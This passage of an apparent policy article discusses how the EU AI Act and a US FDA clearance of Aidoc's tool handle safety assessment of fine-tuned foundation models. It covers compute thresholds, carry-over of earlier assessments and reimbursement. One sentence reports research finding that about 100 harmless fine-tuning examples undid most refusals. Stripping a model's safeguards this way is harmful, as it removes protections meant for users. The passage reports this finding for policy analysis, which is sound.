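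Separate rules cover high-risk AI systems, including some products that already need safety approval and systems used for tasks such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. Their providers have to manage risks, check data quality, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. An organisation that builds a high-risk system for its own use also counts as a provider. A system is not presumed to meet these requirements just because the developer of its base model has met every duty.

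Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. An assume–guarantee contract for the base could be part of this agreement.

The letter assistant may not count as high-risk, because drafting discharge letters is not among the uses the Act lists. It could still count as high-risk if regulators treated it as a medical device. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

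### When fine-tuning makes someone a model provider

A company that fine-tunes a base model changes the model that the developer documented, so the law has to decide who is responsible for the result. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission proposed that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

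Almost no hospital would come close. A common estimate for the number of operations in training is

6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

where tokens are words or parts of words. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 letters. If each letter and its notes come to 3,000 tokens and the hospital makes three passes through the data, training takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³, more than 100,000 times what the hospital used.

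If the hospital could not find out how much computing the original model's training took, the guidelines would apply a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations, still about 15,000 times the hospital's total. The Commission acknowledged that few current modifications would reach the threshold.

A modifier who did reach the computing threshold would have to document only the modification, such as the new training data. This is sensible because it spares small organisations from repeating the original developer's work, which they could not do. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, since 100 harmless examples were enough to undo most refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

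As a result, a fine-tuned version may not be covered by either set of duties. The base developer's documents describe the model before the change, and the hospital changes the model too little to have to produce documents of its own. The provider of the finished system must still test it if it is high-risk. Otherwise, neither set of rules requires anyone to check whether the base's safety results still hold.

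The rule for systems has no computing threshold. Someone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if they change only the written instructions. This is the better test for assurance, because a new purpose brings new hazards whether or not the weights change.

### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act, contains an explicit rule for carry-over that applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate such a model, but can skip this for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

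The earlier model must qualify as a safe reference, which generally means that it has passed the full risk assessment and that the developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

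This is more demanding than comparing average scores, since one worrying difference is enough to rule out relying on the earlier assessment. It is also more plausible for abilities than for behaviour. A quick test may well show that a new model knows no more about making pathogens than its predecessor. But a few quick tests could easily miss a change in what a model is willing to do, because safety scores often move in opposite directions.

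The rule will rarely help people who make small specialised versions, because they are seldom required to do the assessment that it lets developers reduce. Its main users will be large developers releasing one model after another. The hospital could still use the method by listing how its version differs from the base, running short tests for each risk, and doing a full assessment wherever it found a reason for doubt.

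### Who pays, and what remains untried

| | US device clearance, as in Aidoc's case | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the base | No separate assessment appears in the public summaries | The developer documents the base, and evaluates it if it poses systemic risk |
| Assessment of the version | The manufacturer tests every condition and the FDA reviews the results | The system's provider assesses it if it is high-risk |
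| Who pays | The manufacturer, which can recover the cost from hospitals | The base developer and the system provider each pay for their own duties |
| What people can reuse | Test scans that serve for several conditions; the argument that two tools are similar | The developer's documentation; for similar models with systemic risk, an earlier assessment |

In October 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, began paying hospitals extra for using Aidoc's 11-condition tool. According to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*, a hospital can receive up to $137.53 for each eligible case, which is 65 per cent of the average cost. That implies an average cost of about $212. Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that the payments can continue for three years. The payments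 are for using the finished tool, so they help fund assessment of the base only if Aidoc chooses to spend some of its income on it.

Aidoc's published clearances do not show what would happen if the company replaced the base model. Both 2026 summaries describe a locked foundation model. A new base would change the weights behind all 15 conditions, and repeating both studies at the same size would take 4,200 condition-by-condition results. If the FDA accepted a smaller study because the old and new versions agreed on most scans, that would be the first clear sign in this series that evidence about one model can reduce the testing needed for another.

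In Europe, no provider has to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody yet knows how much of a base developer's documentation an assessor will accept as evidence.
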